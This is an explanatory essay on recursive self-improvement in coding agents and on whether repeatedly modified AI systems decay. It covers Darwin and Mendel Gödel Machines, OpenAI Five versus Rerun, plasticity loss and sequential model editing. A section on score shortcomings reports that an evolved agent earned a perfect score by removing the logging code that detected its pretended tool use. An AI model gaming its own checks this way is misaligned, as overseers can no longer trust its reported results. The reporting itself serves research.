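The first agent was deliberately simple. It had a language model with frozen weights (Claude 3.5 Sonnet), a tool for running commands, and a tool that could only view or overwrite whole files. This agent was also the first entry in an archive of versions. Each step then runs as follows:

1. The system picks a parent from the archive at random, favouring agents that score well and have few working children.
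2. A second model, OpenAI's o1, usually reads the log of a task that the parent failed, and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent makes this change to a copy of its own code, which becomes the child.
4. The system tests the child on 10 coding tasks. If the child can still edit code, it gets 50 more, and the best agents get a further 140.
5. A child that still works joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent.

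The chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

1 / (1 + e^(−10(s − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

where s is the share of tasks that the agent solves and n is its number of working children. An agent that solves 50% and has nine working children gets a weight of 0.05. One that solves only 20% but has no children gets 0.047, almost the same. The system therefore keeps returning to weak versions that it has hardly explored.

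Over 80 steps, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 20% to 50%. The best open-source agent designed by people scored 51% on the same tasks. The run had far fewer than 80 generations, because each step produced one child, only about half of the children worked, and those were spread across the branches of a tree. The run took two weeks and cost about $22,000, or $275 per child. Most of the money was probably spent on tests, since running one agent on 60 tasks costs about $350.

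The best agent could view part of a file and replace a single piece of text. It also made several attempts at a task and had a model choose among them. These changes also helped when the agent ran on other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first agent solved 19% of the tasks and the best agent solved 59.5%.

### What the archive changes

Zhang, Hu and colleagues also ran versions of the system with parts removed. Polyglot is a second benchmark, with exercises in several programming languages.

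| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| First agent, before any edits | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always edits the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| First agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, always edits the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The version without an archive most resembles a product in use, because it has to carry every working change forward. It hardly improved, but it also accepted any child that worked, however badly it scored, whereas a software team would normally undo a change that made its product much worse. Like such a team, the version that always edited the best agent could abandon bad edits, and it made about two thirds of the full system's gain on both benchmarks.

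The remaining differences are less certain on SWE-bench, where each version ran only once. Rong He (2026), in *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*, simulated the runs from their published logs. In the simulations, the full system's best score usually fell between 37% and 65%, and the version with a fixed editor reached 31% to 59%, so luck could explain the 11-point gap. The Polyglot result is more reliable, since three runs of the full system averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of only 2.3 points.

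Branching weakens the analogy with Lehman's programs. A company can rarely go back to its software of five years ago, because customers' data and other programs depend on the current version, and the old one lacks features that people now use. The Darwin Gödel Machine has no users and its tasks stay the same, so a version from step 10 is still just as good a starting point at step 70. The archive also lets the system keep building on a version that is temporarily worse. In the best agent's lineage, two versions scored lower than their parents before a later descendant beat every earlier version.

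*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea of undoing self-modifications to Schmidhuber's work in the 1990s on programs that backtracked when their changes stopped helping. It also describes EURISKO, a program from the early 1980s that rewrote its own problem-solving rules. Its user had to remove unproductive rules by hand, which was a kind of anti-regressive work.

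### What the scores miss

An archive of earlier agents only helps against damage that lowers an agent's score. Each surviving lineage still accumulates the edits made along it, so the gradual loss of adaptability that worries Hanson could go unnoticed.

The agents also found ways to raise a score without doing what it was meant to measure. In a side experiment, Zhang, Hu and colleagues tried to stop the model from pretending to use tools. They scored each agent from 0 to 2, using markers in its logs to detect the pretending. One agent legitimately scored 1.67. Another scored a perfect 2 by removing the code that logged the markers, so the check had nothing to detect.

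Old scores can also become wrong when requirements change. In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models repeatedly optimise programs that check permissions. A typical optimisation stored the result of a permission check and checked again only when the user's access token changed. The researchers then introduced permissions that someone could withdraw without changing the token. The optimised program kept acting on withdrawn permissions, while the slower original remained correct because it checked every time.

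The experiment tracked 48 archives after such changes. In 22 of them, the old scores kept an unsafe program in use until the end, although each of those 22 also contained a correct program. When the system retested its stored programs and continued from there, all 48 ended with a program that was correct on the main tests, and 43 ended with one that was correct on a separate set.

This is an example of Lehman's first law applied to an archive, because the world changed while the stored programs stayed the same. The remedy is to retest the programs, which takes more work as the archive grows. At the Darwin Gödel Machine's prices, retesting its roughly 40 working agents on 60 tasks each would cost about $14,000.

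### Scoring a whole line of descendants

An agent with a high score is not always a good ancestor. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* calls this a mismatch between performance and "metaproductivity", and proposes judging an agent by the results of its descendants as well as its own. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, give the formula. If an agent and all its descendants have solved S tasks and failed F, the system draws a random number for that agent with an average of

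(1 + S) / (2 + S + F)

and edits the agent with the highest draw. Suppose agent A solves 6 of 10 tasks, but its descendants solve only 20 of 60. Agent B solves 5 of 10, and its descendants solve 36 of 60. A has the better score, but its average draw is 27/72, or 0.38, against 42/72, or 0.58, for B. The system will usually edit B.

This is the closest any of these systems comes to selecting for code that is easy to improve. If an agent's code had become too tangled to build on, its descendants would do badly and the system would turn to other lines of descent. But a low score doesn't necessarily mean the code is tangled, because descendants also do badly if the agent has already found most of the available improvements.

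The Mendel Gödel Machine, from August 2026, keeps this method of choosing parents but gives the editor more evidence. Besides looking at one failed task, it can compare an agent's behaviour on two tasks, or compare two agents from different lines on the same task. With the same small model and the same number of tests, it did better than the Huxley version on both benchmarks:

| | Start | Huxley | Mendel |
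|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, 60 tasks | 68.3% | 73.3% | 78.3% |
| Polyglot, 60 tasks | 50.8% | 77.9% | 93.2% |

The SWE-bench advantage is three tasks. The Polyglot advantage is much larger, and it shrank when Liu and colleagues removed either of the new comparisons. But each run made only 24 edits, a short history for testing Lehman's laws. Liu and colleagues also warn that better evidence doesn't guarantee an edit that is "correct, general, or maintainable".

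*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) describes ELITE, a system that includes something like routine upkeep. ELITE makes several children from the same parent, compares their code, and writes one new version that combines the compatible changes, leaving out any that the model judges redundant, conflicting or needlessly complex. While it evolves, it checks that its candidates run but never tests them on coding tasks. It still rose from 60.0% to 85.6% on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, close to the Darwin version's 86.7% and the Huxley version's 88.3%. It also finished 8.8 times as fast as the Darwin version. So an agent can improve a lot without using benchmark scores to choose between its edits, although harnesses under ordinary development, like Qwen Code, do not always do so.

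### Whether edits fix what they aim at

The Darwin Gödel Machine shows o1 a task that the parent agent failed and has it propose an improvement. It mostly picks this task at random from all the parent's failures, which allowed Rong He to test whether the feedback matters. If it does, the child should solve that task more often than the parent's other failures. Of 145 edits in the logs, 12 fixed the task that had prompted them, compared with about 16 expected by chance. The test would probably have detected an advantage of eight percentage points or more. One possible reason for finding no advantage is that o1 is told to propose general improvements, and the agent that writes the code never sees the failed task.

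On SWE-bench, a typical edit repaired about 7 of 58 tasks and broke about 6. Some of these changes are due to chance, because each agent attempted each task only once. The average gain was 1.1 points, with a standard deviation across edits of about 6.4 points after allowing for noise. If ten edits vary that much around an average effect of zero, the best will typically score about 10 points higher than its parent. Rong He simulated the whole run with edits of this kind, and the median best score was 51%, almost exactly the real result. Because the simulation used figures from the same run, it shows that selection could have produced the rise but doesn't establish that it did.

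In further experiments, a small model revised its own written instructions after seeing a failed question and the correct answer. This time, the revisions repaired that question more often than others. But when the original instructions contained no planted errors, a typical revision repaired about 10 failures and broke about 44 correct answers. More than half of the broken answers failed because of their form, often because the model had rewritten a line about the length and format of answers. Every answer depended on that line, much as every Linux driver depends on the kernel's interface. In a later experiment, the model couldn't edit the answer format and broke far fewer answers.

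### Whether later edits get harder

The main results for the Darwin and Mendel machines do not show how code size, complexity or the cost of an edit changes from one generation to the next, and nobody appears to have published such figures for any system of this kind. Liu and colleagues compare the token costs of different types of edit, but not those of early and late edits. Zhang, Hu and colleagues mention that their better agents tended to cost more to run, but do not say how the cost changed over time. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) lists "harness bloat" among the field's open problems.

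Rong He found that in the Darwin run on SWE-bench, the average effect of an edit fell by 2.1 points for every ten generations. This is indirect evidence of a growing maintenance burden, but a shrinking supply of useful improvements would also produce such a decline.

The share of edits that produced a working agent is more informative. When agents edited themselves, the share rose from 43% in the first half of the SWE-bench run to 55% in the second. When the first agent made every edit, the share fell from 42% to 23%. Across both benchmarks, the first agent's odds of producing a working agent were about 60% lower when the agent it was editing scored 10 points higher.

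The fixed editor used the same model and tools throughout, so the evolving code seems to have become harder for it to change. This may have more to do with length than with tangled structure, since the first agent could only edit a file by writing out the whole file again. By then, the agents that edited themselves had better tools, and their success rate went up. In this short run, the agents' ability to change code grew faster than the difficulty of changing it, which is one way the argument from Lehman's laws can fail.

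### Bloat in genetic programming

Automatically modified programs can grow even when their task stays the same. In genetic programming, which John Koza popularised in a 1992 book, a computer starts with small random programs and scores them on a fixed task. It then makes new programs by swapping or randomly changing pieces of the better ones. Researchers found that the programs kept getting longer after their scores had almost stopped improving, a problem they call bloat. Much of the extra code does nothing, such as a long calculation whose result the program multiplies by zero.

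William Langdon and Riccardo Poli argued in 1997 that selection itself causes bloat. For every short program, a huge number of longer ones behave the same way. Once improvements become rare, most surviving programs only do as well as their parents, and most of the possible programs that do as well are long. Another explanation is that useless code protects useful code. If 90 of a program's 100 instructions do nothing, a random change to one instruction has a 90% chance of doing no harm.

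Bloat can occur even when requirements do not change, so a fixed benchmark would not prevent it. It differs from the decay in Lehman's second law, which tangles a program so that edits have too many side effects. Random edits to a bloated program tend to have no effect, and the program wastes time and memory.

Koza limited the size of programs directly, by allowing at most 17 levels of nesting. Other researchers prefer the shorter of two equally good programs, or subtract a penalty for length from the score. The size of the penalty matters. If programs reproduce in proportion to their scores, and the random changes favour neither longer nor shorter programs, then

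expected change in average length = Cov(length, score) / average score

where Cov is the covariance, which is positive if longer programs tend to score higher. Take two programs of length 10 that score 4, and two of length 20 that score 6. The covariance is 5 and the average score is 5, so the average length should rise from 15 to 16 in the next generation. In 2008, Poli and Nicholas McPhee showed that a penalty of Cov(length, score) / Var(length) per unit of length stops this growth. Here the variance is 25, so the penalty is 0.2 and all four programs end up with a score of 2. The growth stops, but the longer programs really were better, and the penalty has cancelled their whole advantage.

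The Darwin Gödel Machine does not penalise length, and it prompts o1 to suggest a feature or tool that the agent could add or improve. But its edits are not random, and a language model can recognise and delete useless code, so the explanations of bloat apply only in part.

Three of the published patches that led to the best SWE-bench agent give a rough idea of the growth. One lengthened the agent's main file from 203 lines to 276. The other two together lengthened the editing tool from 155 lines to 242, although the second also removed the old command for overwriting files. The three patches also added 196 lines of tests. A simple penalty on lines of code would have penalized the agent for those tests, even though they make later changes safer.

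## Neural networks modified again and again, or trained afresh

The Darwin Gödel Machine edits its own code but not its model's weights. From June 2018 to April 2019, by contrast, OpenAI kept training the weights of OpenAI Five, a neural network that learned to play the video game Dota 2. During that time the company also changed the network's structure, its inputs and the version of the game it played. It then trained a second network from scratch. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes both networks.

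Some of the changes came from outside, as Lehman's first law would predict. Valve, the game's publisher, released new versions with new items and rules, and OpenAI Five had to learn them to play against people. OpenAI's engineers also kept adding parts of the game they had left out at first. They made a major change about every two weeks, while training a strong player from scratch took months.

### Surgery on a trained network

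The engineers called their method surgery. Immediately after a change, the new network had to play as well as the old one, even if it had more weights. Suppose two units in one layer have outputs of 3 and 5, and a unit in the next layer multiplies them by 2 and 1 and adds the results, which gives 11. To add a third unit, the engineers give it random incoming weights, so it produces some arbitrary output such as 7. But they set its outgoing weight to zero:

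2 × 3 + 1 × 5 + 0 × 7 = 11

The network plays exactly as before, and further training changes the zero if the new unit is useful. New inputs worked the same way.

After some changes, the new network matched the old one only approximately. In August 2018 the engineers doubled the network's main layer, which keeps track of what has happened in the game, from 2,048 units to 4,096. This layer feeds its output back into itself, so new units whose weights started at zero would have stayed identical to each other. The engineers instead gave them random weights small enough not to hurt the network's play.

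They added new actions gradually, in a growing share of the training games. Once, they instead gave the network control of a new action in every game. It used the action badly, and its whole strategy shifted to suit games full of such mistakes.

Surgery could add parts but rarely remove them. Obsolete inputs stayed in the network, fixed at a constant value. An abandoned experiment left behind 128 learned numbers that no longer depended on the game. A team member found by accident that setting them to zero let the network win about 55% of games against the unmodified version. These numbers were like dead code in an old program, except that they slightly weakened the network's play.

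OpenAI Five played a fifth of its training games against older versions of itself, so the engineers also had to perform the same surgery on every old version to make it run with the new code. This work increased as the collection of old versions grew.

### The fresh run

In May 2019, after OpenAI Five had beaten the Dota 2 world champions, OpenAI started training a new network called Rerun. It began with random weights and trained on the final version of the game and code. After two months it won more than 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five, and it was still improving when OpenAI stopped training it. OpenAI Five, which had been patched repeatedly during training, had levelled off at a lower skill.

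| | OpenAI Five | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Training period | 10 months | 2 months |
| Computation for updating weights, in petaflop/s-days | 770 ± 50 | 150 ± 5 |
| Main layer | 2,048 units, then 4,096 | 4,096 units |
| Game version and inputs | Changed repeatedly | Final version throughout |
| Training settings | Changed by trial and error | Simple schedule based on earlier lessons |
| Divine Rapier, an item in the game | Allowed from November 2018 | Banned |

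(A petaflop/s-day is a million billion operations per second, kept up for a day.)

A rebuilt network beat a heavily modified one with a fifth of the computation, which fits Hanson's claim that trained systems rot. But the result can't show how much lasting damage the surgery did, because surgery was only one of several differences listed in the table. OpenAI Five also spent months learning older rules, some of that time with half the main layer, and went through failed experiments with its training settings, which Rerun avoided.

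A better test would make the same new change to an early and a late copy of the patched network, and compare how much training each needed to recover. Berner and colleagues don't report such a test. Their list of successful changes has thirteen dates in 2018 and only two in 2019, which might mean that changes had become harder to make. But a team preparing to play the world champions would also have good reason to avoid changing its player.

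Berner and colleagues say that Rerun would have been impossible without what the engineers had learned in the first ten months. If the engineers had started again after each of about twenty major changes, with each run taking as much compute and time as Rerun, they would have needed 3,000 petaflop/s-days and 40 months. The patched network and Rerun together took 920 petaflop/s-days and about a year of training. Patching therefore took much less compute and time while the engineers were still finding out what to build.

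### Loss of plasticity

OpenAI Five's long training may have held it back. Neural networks that learn one task after another can gradually get worse at learning new ones, a problem researchers call loss of plasticity. It differs from catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills as it learns new ones.

Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) demonstrated the effect in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*. They gave image-recognition networks thousands of small tasks, each requiring the network to tell two kinds of picture apart, such as cats and houses. Every task had 1,200 training images and was about as hard as the last. The networks reached up to 88% accuracy on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, they did about as well as, or worse than, a linear network, which has no hidden layers.

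Another of their experiments is a cleaner version of the comparison with Rerun. A network learned to recognise five kinds of image, then ten, and so on up to a hundred, with access to all the images so far. At each stage the researchers also trained a fresh network on the same images with the same settings. At first the older network did better because its earlier learning helped. After 40 kinds of image it began to fall behind, and by the end it was 5% less accurate, a gap for which its history is the only plausible cause.

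In the ageing networks, many units had become inactive or nearly identical, and the weights had grown large. Dohare and colleagues also trained a simulated walking robot with PPO, the learning algorithm OpenAI Five used. The robot's performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, even though its environment had not changed. OpenAI Five was far larger and never collapsed like this, so the experiment shows only that loss of plasticity is a possible reason for its plateau.

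Their remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps a running score u of how much each unit contributes:

u ← 0.99u + 0.01 × |output| × (sum of the sizes of its outgoing weights)

The algorithm periodically resets the unit with the lowest score, giving it new random incoming weights and setting its outgoing weights to zero, as OpenAI's engineers did in surgery. In the experiment with a hundred kinds of image, resetting about one unit in a layer of 512 every 200 updates was enough to eliminate the loss of plasticity. Penalising large weights, a simpler method, also worked well in several of the experiments.

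Resetting idle units adds no ability but keeps the network able to change, so it resembles Lehman's anti-regressive work. However, the algorithm resets units at the same rate late in training as early on. This is evidence against the premise that upkeep must take a growing share of the effort, at least for small image networks.

Language models are more relevant to current AI. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained eight models with 5 million to 314 million weights, not counting those that represent the vocabulary. Each model learned eight languages in turn, on 5 billion tokens of each, and then went through the languages again. After each round, the researchers trained a copy of each model on Vietnamese to measure how quickly it learned, then discarded the copy.

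Every model eventually became slower at learning Vietnamese, and the larger ones held out longer. The onset roughly followed the curve

T = 0.000013 × P^0.8269

where P is the number of weights and T is the number of 5-billion-token blocks before the loss begins. Doubling a model's size delays the loss by a factor of about 1.8. For a model with a billion weights the formula gives 360 blocks, or 1.8 trillion tokens, and for one with 7 billion it gives about 9 trillion. These are extrapolations well beyond the largest model tested. They do fit *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025), in which billion-weight models adapted less well after more than 2 trillion tokens of training, while models with 7 billion showed no consistent decline at 2 trillion.

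The decline in the multilingual experiment was small, and differences between the languages were often large enough to hide it. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues couldn't find a single cause. Inactive units and large weights became more common in many of the models, but neither tracked the decline reliably, so it is less clear what kind of upkeep a language model would need.

Neural networks seem to lose more of their ability to learn when tasks change suddenly. In *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, Liu and Mou (2026) blended each task into the next instead of switching at once, and the networks kept much more of that ability. They argue that the usual experiments exaggerate the loss because the real world mostly changes gradually. A word such as "sick" can gain a new meaning while people still use the old one.

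Gradual change may not entirely prevent the loss of plasticity. When Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues trained three of their smaller models on a steady mixture of all eight languages, the models still lost it. One model with 27 million weights had trained on 475 billion tokens of the mixture when it became slower at learning Vietnamese than it was in its first test, compared with 320 billion when the languages took turns.

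### Editing one fact after another

Developers can also change a model's factual answers without retraining it. Model editing calculates a small change to the weights that makes the model give a new answer to a question, such as who leads a country. A good edit also works when someone rephrases the question, and it does not change answers to unrelated questions.

A single edit to a model usually does little harm, but thousands in a row can ruin it. *MEMOIR* (2025) compares several editing methods on a version of Meta's LLaMA-3 model. Each score, where 1 is perfect, averages how well the edits worked, how well they carried over to rephrased questions, and how well the model preserved its answers to unrelated questions.

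| Method | After 7,000 edits | After 15,000 edits |
|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 0.00 | Not tested |
| AlphaEdit | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| WISE | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| GRACE | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| MEMOIR | 0.92 | 0.88 |

MEMIT and AlphaEdit change the model's existing weights. GRACE and WISE keep edits in a separate memory, which protects the model, but this memory tends to grow with every edit.

*Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) offers an explanation for the damage. A layer's weights amplify some input patterns much more than others, and the model's general abilities depend on the patterns amplified most. Repeated edits gradually distort those patterns. The paper's method, REVIVE, removes the part of each edit that would interfere with them, so the model can withstand many more edits.

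The largest test so far is by Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025), who made up to 2 million edits in *UltraEdit*. For each fact, their method records the activity in a layer and the direction in which the layer's output should move. It rescales these measurements using their average and spread over all edits so far, then looks for a change Δ to the weights that makes

‖HΔ − V‖² + ‖Δ‖²

as small as possible. H holds the layer's activity for a batch of facts, and V holds the desired changes in its output. The first term is small if the edits work, and the second is small if the weights hardly move.

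In LLaMA-3, 85.7% of the edits worked after 20,000 edits and 83.5% after 2 million. When Gu and colleagues stopped updating the running averages, the success rate over 20,000 edits in another test fell from 84% to 1%. Updating them takes no more work for the millionth edit than for the thousandth. The model's general abilities barely changed after 20,000 edits, but Gu and colleagues did not check them after 2 million.

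In *More Edits, More Stable*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested directly for a growing burden. They made a long series of edits with methods that keep such running averages, and measured how well the second half of the edits worked. They then made only the second half, starting from the original model. Those edits worked less well without the earlier ones, whereas they should have worked better if the earlier edits were a burden.

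Ma and colleagues explain that the early edits improve the running averages, which makes later edits more precise. So the benefit may come from the editing method having more data rather than from the weights becoming easier to edit. Changing a fact is also a much smaller modification than teaching a model a new skill. Still, the experiment compares the same changes with and without earlier edits, as a test of Lehman's second law should, and the result is the opposite of what the law would suggest.

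### Why weights don't tangle the way code does

A network can learn more without growing much. Between August 2018 and April 2019, OpenAI Five learned to handle more heroes, items and actions, but its number of weights rose only about 1%, from 156.7 million to 158.5 million. The computation needed for each decision therefore hardly grew, whereas Qwen Code needed 71% more tokens for the same tasks in its later releases.

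Weights also have no readable structure that someone has to keep tidy. Training adjusts millions of weights according to their effect on the result, without anyone having to understand them first. Networks do start out worse than most programs in one respect, because almost any weight can affect almost any output. But that is true throughout training, so it can't explain a burden that grows.

When a network's size is fixed, new learning has to use the same weights as old learning, so repeated change can make the network forget or leave it less able to learn. More training can repair some of this damage, and a larger network can postpone it.

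Retraining also differs from rewriting a program. When Claude ported Bun to another programming language, it carried over most of the old structure. A network trained from random weights doesn't inherit its predecessor's weights or any damage accumulated in them. The developers don't have to translate the old network or know what was wrong with it, as long as they still have the data and code to train a new one.

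### The burden around the network

That condition is the weak point of the argument, because data and training code can accumulate problems of their own. Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google made this case in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015). They wrote that machine learning code might make up at most 5% of a mature system. The rest moves data around and connects the parts.

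Their principle is "Changing Anything Changes Everything". If developers change one input to a model, retraining may change how the model uses all the others. Suppose a shop switches to new product numbers but leaves the old ones in its data for a while. The model still relies on the old numbers for some products. A year later somebody deletes the code that fills them in, and the predictions fail, although nobody has changed the model. Tools can trace which parts of a program use a piece of code, but few such tools existed for data.

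Some shortcuts make later improvements harder, as Lehman described. If a model is nearly right for a new purpose, a team may train a second model to correct its output, and then a third to correct the second. Improving the first model can then make the whole system worse, because the others were trained to correct its old mistakes. Developers also tend to leave failed experiments in the code as optional branches. Sculley and colleagues mention the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because of obsolete code of this kind.

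Retraining removes none of these problems, since the new model learns from the same data through the same code. It can also add work, because a threshold that engineers set by hand, such as the score above which a filter treats a message as spam, may not suit the new model. Each new model also needs its own tests, such as the evaluations Anthropic runs when it changes Claude Code's instructions.

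Sculley and colleagues drew on their experience at Google and didn't measure the maintenance burden or its growth. They admit that technical debt has no strict metric, and that a team's speed is a poor guide to how much debt it has. Their paper is good evidence that maintenance doesn't disappear when a model replaces hand-written rules. But this part of the burden is in ordinary software and data, which coding agents can increasingly clean up.

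### When a fresh start is affordable

According to Dohare and colleagues, developers who have a lot of new data usually discard the old network and train a new one on the old and new data together. For a large language model, this can cost millions of dollars each time.

Suppose a model receives one unit of data a month, and each unit takes one unit of training. A model that learns continuously needs 24 units of training over two years. Retraining from scratch on all the data every month would take 1 + 2 + … + 24 = 300 units. Retraining only when the data have doubled, in months 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, takes 31. If the developers also update the current model every month in between, the total is at most 55. Occasional fresh starts therefore take much less training than monthly ones, and they limit how long any damage can build up.

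Time can limit retraining more than cost does. OpenAI switched to a new version of Dota 2 eight days before its match against the world champions, and training a new network from scratch would have taken two months. A developer in that position has to modify the old network, at least until a new one is ready.

OpenAI lost little data by starting again, because both networks learned from games against themselves and Rerun could play new ones. An AI that had learned from years of conversations or laboratory work could not repeat them. Its developers could train a successor on the records, but the successor would lack anything the AI had learned from unrecorded experience. A partial restart loses less. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes methods that periodically reset only the last layers of a network and keep its stored experience, so the network can learn from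 it again.

Even complete records might not be enough, because the order of learning can matter. When OpenAI first tried to train Rerun with all the final items, its play could get worse because of Divine Rapier, an item that a hero drops on dying and the enemy can pick up. OpenAI Five had coped with the item, possibly because the engineers added it only after making each hero's reward depend entirely on the team's success. The engineers solved the problem by banning the item, but an AI could not leave out a skill it needed.
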